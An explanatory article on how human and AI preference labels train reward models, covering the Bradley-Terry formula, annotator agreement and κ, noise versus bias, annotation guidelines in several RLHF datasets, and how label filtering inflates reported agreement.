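# Human and AI preference labels for reward models: quality, cost and the limits of annotation guidelines

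## How preference labels train a reward model, and what makes a label good

A reward model is a program, usually a language model itself, that gives a numerical score to a response written by another language model. Developers use the scores to train chat assistants, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model learns to score responses from preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. The annotator may be a person, often a contractor working from written guidelines, or a language model prompted to do the same job. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people provide the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when language models do.

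Public preference datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of labels, and a reward model learns from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. How much harm the wrong labels do depends on the kind of mistake. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, such as lapses of attention, but doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. Much of the argument over human and AI labels is about how much of each kind of mistake they contain.

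### From one comparison to a score

PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models, contains a prompt that asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and it is good to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this pair as its running example.

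The annotator records which of two responses is better, and some interfaces also ask how much better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no tie option, which Anthropic used for its early models, and a five-point scale that allows ties. Almost everyone discards the strength of the preference for training and keeps only "chosen" and "rejected".

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer (the one that predicts the next word) and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. The network turns the prompt and response together into a long list of features, 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Running it once on each answer gives two scores, r_A and r_B. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores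 to the label:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. If one leads by one point, its chance rises to 73%. A two-point lead raises it to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to predict the result of a game in the same way.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed labels more probable under the formula. For each pair, this means reducing the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Before training, the two answers about South Africa score about the same, so the penalty is 0.69, and the update pushes the score of GPT-4's answer up and that of Flan-T5's answer down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model still gives to the rejected answer, which is 0.5 at the start and only about 0.05 once the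 right answer leads by three points. Labeling mistakes therefore push hardest on easy pairs. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair where the model already has the right answer three points ahead, the push is about 0.95 in the wrong direction.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for such mistakes in its formula. Annotators compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds on an average pair. The fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answered at random, so no predicted preference could exceed 95%, however much better one clip was than the other. Researchers have since applied the same basic method to text.

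The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score changes no predictions. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

The formula also places all responses to a prompt on one scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is one point, so A must beat C by two points, or 88% of the time. The formula therefore cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model also treats all annotators as having the same underlying preferences. If 27% of them choose B over A, the model treats their choices as random variation and cannot record that they wanted something different. Some researchers add a reliability number β for each annotator, which changes the probability to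 σ(β(r_A − r_B)). With β at 0.5, a response with a one-point lead wins 62% of the time instead of 73%. This adjustment accounts for careless annotators, but not for careful annotators with different values.

Lambert doubts that human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula at all: they change during labelling, depend on how the interface frames the question, and cover many qualities (helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length) that the reward model has to combine into one number. That single number nonetheless makes the next step, reinforcement learning, possible. The algorithm has the assistant write new responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant to raise its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model but relies on the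 same formula.

### Who does the labelling

RLAIF changes one step in this procedure by having a language model choose the better response. The developer gives the model instructions, the user's prompt and both responses, then stores its choice as the label. The best-known version is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as having two parts. In one, a model criticises and rewrites its own responses using a written list of principles, the constitution. In the other, a model compares two responses using a principle from that list, and its choices become preference labels.

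Once the labels are collected, the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty and the reinforcement learning work the same way whether a human or an AI chose between the responses. A fair comparison of human and AI labels therefore uses the same prompts and responses and changes only the labels. Studies that also change the responses or the amount of data mix the effect of the annotator with the effects of those changes.

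### Reliability, validity and usefulness

People who call a label "good" may mean that it is reliable, valid or useful. A label is reliable if another annotator would have given the same one, valid if it measures what the developer wanted to measure, and useful if training on such labels yields a better model.

The South African example shows how easily validity can fail without anyone noticing. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer, more polite and more cautious. We can't tell from a single label which of these the annotator was rewarding, and a reward model will learn from whichever feature best separates the chosen from the rejected responses across the whole dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) counted how often superficial features like those in its title occurred in the responses people had chosen and in those they had rejected,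 using 2,500 examples from the Skywork dataset, the training data of four reward models it studied. The counts were uneven, so a reward model could use these features as a shortcut for predicting which response people prefer. The imbalance alone doesn't prove that annotators liked the features for their own sake, since better answers may simply be longer, but a reward model can learn the shortcut in either case.

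Reliability offers no protection here. Annotators who always pick the longer response agree with one another every time, and their labels measure length.

Usefulness is even harder to judge from the labels themselves. Developers usually test a reward model on further comparisons, counting how often it ranks the preferred response higher. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the aim is a better assistant, and a reward model that predicts labels well may still train the assistant badly. Developers can find out whether the labels are useful only by training an assistant and testing it, which costs far more than asking two people the same question. This is presumably one reason agreement gets so much attention.

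### What an agreement figure implies

Agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. The raw figure flatters annotators, since two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. A weighted form, for labels that also record how strong the preference is, penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In a balanced two-way choice, where each annotator picks the left-hand response half the time, c is 0.5 and the formula reduces to κ = 2a − 1. Agreement of 73% then gives κ = 0.46, and agreement of 63% gives 0.26.

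κ depends on how evenly the labels are split between categories. If each annotator labels 80% of items "safe" and 20% "unsafe", chance alone yields 68% agreement, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same 73% agreement then gives a κ of only 0.16. Two projects with equal agreement can therefore have very different κ, and κ is hard to interpret when the category proportions aren't reported.

With some further assumptions, agreement also gives an error rate. Suppose that every pair has a true answer, and that each annotator gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two annotators give the same label when both are right or both are wrong, so

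a = (1 − e)² + e²

Multiplying out and rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)², and hence

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies that each annotator errs on about 16% of pairs, and agreement of 63% implies about 25%. The error rate is well below the disagreement rate because a mistake by just one annotator is enough to make the two disagree.

Under the same assumptions, a developer can improve accuracy by paying more annotators. The majority label from three annotators is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, where e is each annotator's error rate.

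| Agreement | κ (balanced) | Error rate, one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 63% | 0.26 | 25% | 15% | 10% |

Each of the assumptions behind these numbers can fail. One assumption is that the annotators are mostly right. The equation for e has a second solution, because annotators who are wrong 84% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, so accepting the 16% figure requires evidence beyond the agreement rate.

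The error rate is also unlikely to be the same for every pair. If 46% of pairs are so clear that nobody errs and the other 54% are so hard that everybody guesses, agreement is again 73%, but the average error rate is 27%. A majority vote of three leaves it at 27%, since three guesses are no better than one. If errors are independent, 16% is the lowest average error rate that fits 73% agreement. Real datasets probably lie between this example and a uniform error rate. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that errors in preference data typically depend on the item, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement.

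The same researchers ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five well-known datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the human labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. It also flagged 6.1% of the AI labels in UltraFeedback and 1.4% of the mixed human and AI labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. The human datasets differ from one another far more than HelpSteer differs from UltraFeedback, which is a reason not to treat human labels as uniform in quality. These percentages are the program's estimates, not measured error rates, and calling a label wrong assumes that the pair had a right answer.

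Some pairs have no right answer. Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. Suppose 84% of readers sincerely prefer one and 16% the other. Any two readers will agree 73% of the time, as before, but nobody has made a mistake. In this case, the calculated error rate is the size of the minority. Taking the majority vote of three readers corrects no errors and only lowers the chance that the label reflects the minority's preference from 16% to 7%. We cannot tell this case from carelessness using agreement figures alone, so anyone who infers an error rate from them has to argue separately that the pairs have right answers.

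### Noise and bias

When a question has a right answer, labeling errors can be random or systematic. Random errors, called label noise, shrink when labels are averaged, but systematic errors, called label bias, remain. A tired contractor who marks Zuma as the right answer adds noise, because a colleague will probably mark the pair correctly. An AI annotator whose training data ended before Ramaphosa replaced Zuma as South Africa's president in 2018 could make the same mistake every time it is asked, and so could every copy of it.

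If each annotator picks the longer answer 60% of the time in pairs where it is the worse one, about 60% of the individual labels will be wrong, however many annotators there are. Majority voting raises the error rate. A majority of three picks the wrong answer 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of a very large panel nearly always. The panel's verdicts also become more consistent as it grows, so the labels look more reliable even though more of them are wrong.

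*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions, and not only annotators' opinions, could bias preference labels. This might happen, for example, if people move between labelling disturbing material and ranking ordinary responses. If the resulting shifts are independent and centred on annotators' usual judgement, they act as noise, which averaging over many labels reduces. Averaging does not remove the effect if the conditions persist and push judgements in one direction, even when annotators do not influence each other. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data showing that such shifts occur.

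Shared conditions can also make annotators' errors correlated, which makes averaging less effective even when the labels have no overall bias. By the usual formula from survey statistics, n labels whose errors have correlation ρ carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels. At a correlation of 0.2, three annotators provide about as much information as two independent ones, and no number of annotators provides more than five independent ones would.

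A developer who has a few human labels and a great many AI labels has to weigh noise against bias directly. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a formula for this. They consider a single training step, in which a batch of labels determines the direction to move the model's weights, and ask how far that direction is likely to be from the ideal one. The expected squared error is

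- with n human labels alone: σ²/n
- with N AI labels alone: B² + σ_f²/N

Here σ² and σ_f² are the variances from one example to the next (σ now denotes a standard deviation, not the Bradley-Terry curve), and B is the bias of the AI labels. More human labels drive the first error towards zero, but more AI labels reduce only the variance and leave B² unchanged. When AI labels are practically unlimited, they give the better step as long as n is below σ²/B². If B is a tenth of σ, the break-even point is 100 human labels in the batch, and if B is a fiftieth of σ, it is 2,500. A biased source can therefore be the better choice for a developer with little human data but the worse one when human data is plentiful. Human labels have no bias term in this formula because Frankel and colleagues assume, without testing it, that they are the truth.

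There is some evidence that reward models average out noise even when each pair has only one label, because the same weights have to fit every pair. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noise that changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The relationship between scale and performance found with clean labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that noisy labels need larger samples to show it clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used a harsher test. With half the training labels made arbitrary, a reward model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench, two standard collections of test comparisons. With all labels random, the scores fell to 0.532 and 0.452.

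Both experiments used artificial noise. The first drew its labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so wrong labels fell mostly on pairs with close scores. The standard reward model assumes this kind of noise. The second made labels arbitrary regardless of what the responses contained. Real annotators' errors need not follow either pattern. The second experiment also included a systematic shift in calibration, and the scores hardly changed. Perhaps such a shift does serious damage only when it correlates with a feature of the responses, such as length, that the reward model can learn.

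Lambert's textbook offers a rule of thumb for choosing between the sources, which is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data is the reverse. Known biases of AI annotators, such as favoring wordy answers, support the second part. If the rule is right, repeated human labels on the same pair should scatter around the right answer, while repeated AI labels should mostly agree, sometimes on the wrong one. More human labels should therefore keep improving a reward model after more AI labels have stopped helping.

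Scatter in preference labels is fairly easy to check by asking for the same judgments again. Bias is harder to check because it has to be measured against a standard. If the standard is what people prefer on average, a representative sample of people is unbiased by definition, so the claim that human labels are unbiased is true but uninformative. If the standard is factual accuracy or the written guidelines, people can be biased too, and high agreement among them would not reveal it.

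## What annotation projects report about their guidelines and agreement

In 2020, OpenAI researchers compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with one another on 73% of the pairs. They had chosen the task, defined a good summary and written the annotators' instructions, so their disagreement didn't come from misreading someone else's rules. Other projects that publish preference labels report agreement ranging from about 63% to a κ of 0.89. These figures vary partly because the projects differed in how they selected annotators, which pairs they counted and which labels they discarded before measuring agreement.

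### Three early projects

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI researchers trained and monitored their annotators. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, hired a few people to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions. New annotators then went through paid training, where for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers stayed on. They could discuss hard cases in a shared chat room and at office hours. To track agreement, the researchers drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool. They dismissed the weakest performers.

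The written instructions list six qualities of a good summary, in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They give no exact weights, because "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Annotators therefore had to learn much of the standard through practice and feedback.

On the subset of pairs that the researchers had labelled most, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points, one standard error), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4). The difference is within the margin of error, and the project had kept the annotators who agreed with the researchers. Across the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Researchers who had discussed the pairs with each other reached 95%, but agreement after discussion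 doesn't measure how often people would reach the same judgement separately.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that, on pairs with enough labels, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If annotators had made independent errors at a uniform rate, agreement would have risen to 78%. If they had purely guessed on the hard pairs, it would not have risen. So on many of the disputed pairs, the annotators must have leaned toward the researchers' choice.

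OpenAI used a similar procedure for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' requests (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers hired about 40 contractors. Because the prompts could touch on controversial subjects, they screened for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. Annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

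Some of these prompts asked for something harmful, so the criteria of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness could conflict. For the training labels, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Annotators who followed their instructions could therefore prefer a response that helped with a harmful request in a training comparison and reject it in the same comparison during the evaluation.

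The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5). A second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test and produced no training labels, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3). Screening therefore doesn't seem necessary for agreement above 70%. It may even lower agreement if it selects people who notice more kinds of harm, though this is a guess.

Anthropic gave annotators much less guidance for its HH-RLHF dataset. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers chat with a model about anything they liked and choose between two replies at each turn. In one part of the project, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. They relied largely on their own intuitions about what "helpful"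 and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected workers by how well they wrote, not by how they labelled, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. When the researchers vetted the workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

The researchers later compared some of the labels with their own judgements and found about 63% agreement, which they call poor. One of the few explicit rules they gave workers, that lying isn't helpful, also had limited effect. They didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

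| Project | Instructions | Basis for selecting annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Six weighted criteria, plus training with feedback | Speed and agreement with researchers | 73–77% with researchers, 72% with each other |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Detailed instructions for each task | Screening test on harm and group preferences | 73% with each other (77% in the unscreened group) |
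| Bai and colleagues | Brief, mostly the workers' own intuitions | Quality of their writing | 63% with researchers |

### Why the gap doesn't measure the guidelines

The differences in agreement between the projects in the table may not be due to their guidelines. Agreement is in the seventies with detailed instructions and 63% with loose ones, but it varied by more than that within the summarisation project, under one set of instructions. There it ranged over 20 points, from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers' own agreement fell from about 80% on easy pairs to about 65% on pairs of summaries by the same model.

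The projects differ in nearly everything that could make pairs easier or harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators judged summaries of at most 48 tokens (roughly, word fragments) against a post they could read in a minute. Bai and colleagues' workers judged replies in open conversations on subjects they chose themselves, so a researcher checking the labels later might not know what the worker had wanted. Stiennon and colleagues also left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which removed some of the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they dismissed annotators who disagreed with the researchers, which raises agreement even if nobody reads the instructions.

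The form of the question also seems to affect agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety when crowdworkers judged them separately, but 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Isolating the effect of the guidelines requires having similar annotators judge the same responses under different instructions.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference collected its labels

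More recent projects publish their guidelines at length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released for training reward models. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 language models wrote the responses. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming questions, and the translation company Translated supplied those for questions in 13 languages other than English.

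Annotators of scientific questions needed a degree in a relevant subject, annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the relevant language. The requirements for general questions were lower. Three to five people labelled each item independently.

Annotators first check whether an item belongs in the dataset. The guidelines list about a dozen reasons to skip one, including personal data, requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and requests for unsafe content. Skipping unsafe requests removes the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Ouyang and colleagues had to settle with a rule. Any agreement figure from this dataset therefore covers a narrower and easier set of questions than theirs.

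Next, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. The annotator then records a preference on a six-point scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so the annotator must either prefer one response or reject both. The annotator justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts, but may not use language models.

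### What a rule looks like

The guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Length and complexity should normally affect the choice only through their effect on these criteria, or when the responses are otherwise tied.

A worked example shows how to weigh errors in two responses to a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city. The other wrongly names England but gives the correct date and city. The first response is preferred despite its two errors, because the user asked about the winner. An annotator who only counted errors would choose the second, so a rule like this can plausibly increase agreement on a class of questions.

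Some rules work as conventions. If the responses seem tied, "you should slightly prefer the shorter one". Annotators who follow this will agree more often, in the way that drivers agree on a side of the road. The extra agreement doesn't mean that they have found a better response, and it gives the labels a small lean towards brevity. (The opposite convention would produce just as much agreement.)

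Even long guidelines leave a good deal to judgement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives annotators of an earlier NVIDIA dataset examples for each strength of preference. The example for "better" is a pair of short paragraphs on renewable energy. According to the sample justification, they approach the question from different angles, and "one could consider" the first response better. Another annotator could just as reasonably have called the first response slightly better, or chosen the second.

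The vendor may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from Scale AI mostly rated one response "better", while overall preferences from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie, although the guidelines were nearly the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or otherwise, to make stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts Translated's annotators labelled may have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. The data can't separate these explanations.

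It is also hard to know whether annotators apply the criteria or only cite them. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used a language model to identify which qualities each annotator's written justification mentioned. Helpfulness appeared in 77.5% of the justifications and correctness in 61.4%. Stylistic qualities appeared in only 5.9%, which the researchers take as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked.

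That conclusion needs qualifying because "style" here means tone, such as whether a response was friendly, polite, funny or persuasive. Length was counted separately and appeared in 23.6% of justifications. The dataset's guidelines also name formatting as the third criterion, so annotators were expected to pay some attention to presentation. More importantly, the justifications contain only reasons that annotators were willing to give an employer who had asked for instruction following and correctness. An annotator drawn to the more confident-sounding answer could sincerely report that it was more accurate. The 5.9% is therefore good evidence of what annotators write, but weaker evidence of what influences their choices.

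### Testing a κ of 0.89

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted κ of 0.890 and describe anything above 0.8 as strong reliability. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and later processing of the labels. They calculate κ after this processing, in which they keep the three labels for each item that agree most with one another and discard the rest. If those three differ by more than two points, the researchers drop the item.

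Suppose annotators choose between A and B by tossing a coin. At least three of any five such labels will be the same, so keeping the three that agree most gives perfect agreement on every item. This raises κ from 0 to 1, even though nobody has read the responses. Keeping three of four labels raises κ to 0.5. If only three labels are collected, there are none to discard and κ stays at 0.

The same thing happens on the real six-point scale. At least three of any five labels must favour the same response, and labels favouring the same response can differ by at most two points (from "slightly better" to "much better"). An item with five labels therefore always passes the test, however much the annotators disagree. The table shows the result of applying both steps to annotators who pick one of the six options at random, calculated by counting all possible combinations of labels.

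| Labels per item | Random items that survive | Weighted κ before | Weighted κ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67% | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0.89 |

These values use the numeric distance between scores, so the step from −1 to 1 counts as two points. Some software counts neighbouring options as one point apart, which gives a κ of 0.76 for three random labels and 0.83 for five. With either method, a κ above 0.8 after this kind of filtering is close to what random clicking can produce, so it is a poor measure of how well the annotators agreed.

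HelpSteer2-Preference used the same processing. Before it, the annotators already agreed more than chance would produce, with a κ of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the closest three labels and dropping items with a wide spread raised κ to 0.843, and removing items whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. The annotators and guidelines stayed the same, so the whole increase came from choosing which labels to count.

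Those stages also matter for comparing the two datasets. Wang and colleagues compare agreement of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference with 0.878 for the earlier dataset. But the 0.878 excludes near-ties, which the 0.890 appears to include, so the comparable figure for the earlier dataset would be 0.843.

### What filtering gains and what it discards

If three annotators call a response much better and a fourth chooses the other one by mistake, filtering removes the mistake before the reward model is trained on it. Both projects also leave out near-ties when they train reward models, so every remaining pair has a clear winner.

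However, part of this clarity comes from the filtering. Once items with a wide spread and items averaging to zero are removed, all the remaining labels for a pair favour the same response and can differ only in how strongly they favour it, so agreement on the winner is 100% by construction.

This affects contested items most. Suppose competent annotators are evenly divided over whether A or B is better. If four people label the pair and split 2–2, the three closest labels still include one from the other side, four points away, and the item is dropped. If a fifth person sides with A, the three votes for A are kept, the two for B are discarded, and the dataset records the same label as if all five had chosen A. Whether a contested item is dropped or recorded as a clear preference thus depends on how many people happened to label it.

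Filtering also removed about 30% of the tasks in HelpSteer2-Preference, leaving 7,118 pairs for the reward model. The rule about wide spreads removed 10% of tasks, and the near-ties that were also dropped made up 22% of the rest. Wang and colleagues explain that a wide spread suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. An item needs another look if annotators missed something, but disagreement on a subjective item may be the most accurate information in the record.

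Filtering also doesn't always help the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out labels that annotators had given with low confidence, and found that these labels were less useful than confident ones but still better to include. Leaving out annotators with poorer agreement rates didn't help either. Their project usually had one label per pair, so removing a label meant losing the pair, while the NVIDIA projects could discard one or two labels and keep the pair. The result still shows that labels with lower agreement can carry useful information.

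A project that filters its labels can avoid most of the confusion by publishing κ before and after filtering, the share of items removed, and the number of labels each item had. The filtered labels may well be better for training, but κ from before filtering is the relevant measure of how far guidelines bring people to the same answer.

### Annotators who use AI

All these figures reflect human judgment only if the annotators chose the labels themselves. The three early projects collected their labels before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An annotator today can paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its preference and justification in less time than it takes to read them. Requiring long written justifications makes this more tempting.

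The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines forbid copying any AI-generated content, and Wang and colleagues state that both vendors took "several measures" to prevent annotators from using language models, without listing them. The ban doesn't show how many annotators complied. Violations may be hard to detect in the justifications, because careful human annotators will also sound rather like a chatbot when they follow the rules, which require complete, grammatical sentences, forbid first-person statements and prescribe the opening words.

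Agreement statistics would not reveal that annotators had consulted a chatbot, and could even improve because of it. Annotators who consult the same model will tend to give the same label, including on pairs where the model is wrong. If three of five annotators do so and the two who read the responses themselves disagree with them, keeping the three closest labels retains the chatbot's choice and discards both human judgments. The item then enters the dataset as a unanimous human preference. Quality control based on agreement may likewise flag the independent annotators as outliers.

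The practice would also make comparisons between human and AI labels less reliable. A dataset sold as human could carry an AI model's biases, and an AI annotator tested against it would look more accurate than it is. Checking for this requires evidence beyond the labels themselves, such as records of time spent on each item or of text pasted into the form, or test items on which chatbots are known to make a particular mistake.

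## Experiments that change the instructions or the question format

To measure the effect of guidelines, researchers have to give similar annotators the same items under different instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes such an experiment on hate speech. The distinction behind the experiment also applies to preference labels, but the numbers don't, because the annotators judged single social media posts instead of pairs of chatbot responses.

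Annotators following prescriptive guidelines apply one stated standard, whatever they think of it, while those following descriptive guidelines give their own views. A social media company that wants a program to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most projects never choose between the two and end up with labels that serve neither purpose.

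Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset seems to mix descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Its crowdworkers followed their own idea of "helpful", as they would under descriptive guidelines, but the researchers judged the workers' labels by their agreement with the researchers' own labels, as if the workers had been given a standard to follow. Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, it may only show that people have different views, so a low κ is weak evidence of poor work.

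### Three sets of instructions for the same posts

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's crowdworking site and randomly divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group gave its own opinion. Another received detailed written criteria and a request to disregard personal feelings. A control group received only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. The table reports Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two annotators.

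| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their own opinion, and on much the same posts, presumably because they still had to decide for themselves what counts as "abusive". The detailed criteria raised agreement by about 20 points.

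That is a large effect, though the design favoured one. The researchers used only posts that had split three earlier annotators two to one, and guidelines have less disagreement to remove on posts where people already agree. The control group's prompt lacked both the criteria and the request to set personal feelings aside, so the experiment can't separate their effects, though the criteria probably account for most of the difference.

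The 94% agreement means that the 20 annotators consistently applied the standard in the guidelines. It doesn't mean they had come to share a view of hate speech, because the instructions told them to leave their own views out. Annotators were assigned to groups at random, so the best estimate of how often these 20 would have agreed when giving their own opinions is the own-opinion group's 74%. A different standard, written in equal detail, might have produced just as much agreement on different labels.

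Labels can also shift a long way without affecting agreement. Agreement and κ together give the chance level of agreement, which shows how evenly a group used the two labels. By this calculation, all three groups put roughly 80% of their labels in one category. The earlier annotators, who were asked a different question, had split their labels on the same posts exactly in half, so the new annotators saw a very different amount of hate speech in them. The agreement figures don't measure this shift because each one compares people within a single group.

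### When a precise definition misses the point

Detailed criteria can also make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a case in which UCLA researchers sorted television shows into categories of violence. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree, and succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, and few viewers would group them together. Kraus and Kroll conclude that no scheme can define a subjective concept exhaustively and still match how people use it. They advise projects to rely on annotators' ordinary understanding instead.

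The lessons of this case and the hate-speech experiment suit different aims, although they seem to contradict each other. If a reward model should predict what users will like, a definition that users would reject makes the labels worse, even if they are consistent. But when the model should enforce a developer's policy on, say, self-harm, the guidelines are meant to replace the annotators' ordinary understanding of "harmful". Preference projects often use a single label for both aims, as OpenAI did when it asked for one ranking that covered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The UCLA case is an anecdote, and projects can't use it to decide how far to define their terms.

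### One rule, two choices

Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer responses that are "concise but complete", and a user asks how long to boil an egg. Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a hard one." Response B gives the same times and adds that they are counted from when the egg goes into boiling water, and that putting the egg in cold water afterwards stops the cooking.

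Anna chooses A because it gives the time the user asked for, and she considers anything more padding. Ben chooses B because A doesn't say when to start the clock, and a user who starts it with the egg in cold water will have an undercooked egg after seven minutes. Both annotators have read and followed the rule, but Anna takes "complete" to mean that the response answers the question as asked, while Ben takes it to mean that the user can now boil an egg.

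Anna and Ben would still disagree if the guidelines put completeness first and used brevity only to break ties. Anna thinks both responses are complete, so she would choose A, the shorter one, while Ben would choose B because he thinks only B is complete. Both would choose B if the guidelines defined a complete answer as one that a beginner could act on without asking again. But that definition would also lead annotators to prefer longer answers to practical questions, including questions from people with experience.

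### Scores and choices

Some researchers have kept the guidelines the same and changed the question format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 postgraduate students judge 720 items from HH-RLHF. In one round, the students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. In another, with the items reshuffled, they chose the better of two responses, or neither, and recorded whether their choice was a little or much better. Two students judged each item in both rounds. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so the study tests the effect of format when annotators have very little guidance.

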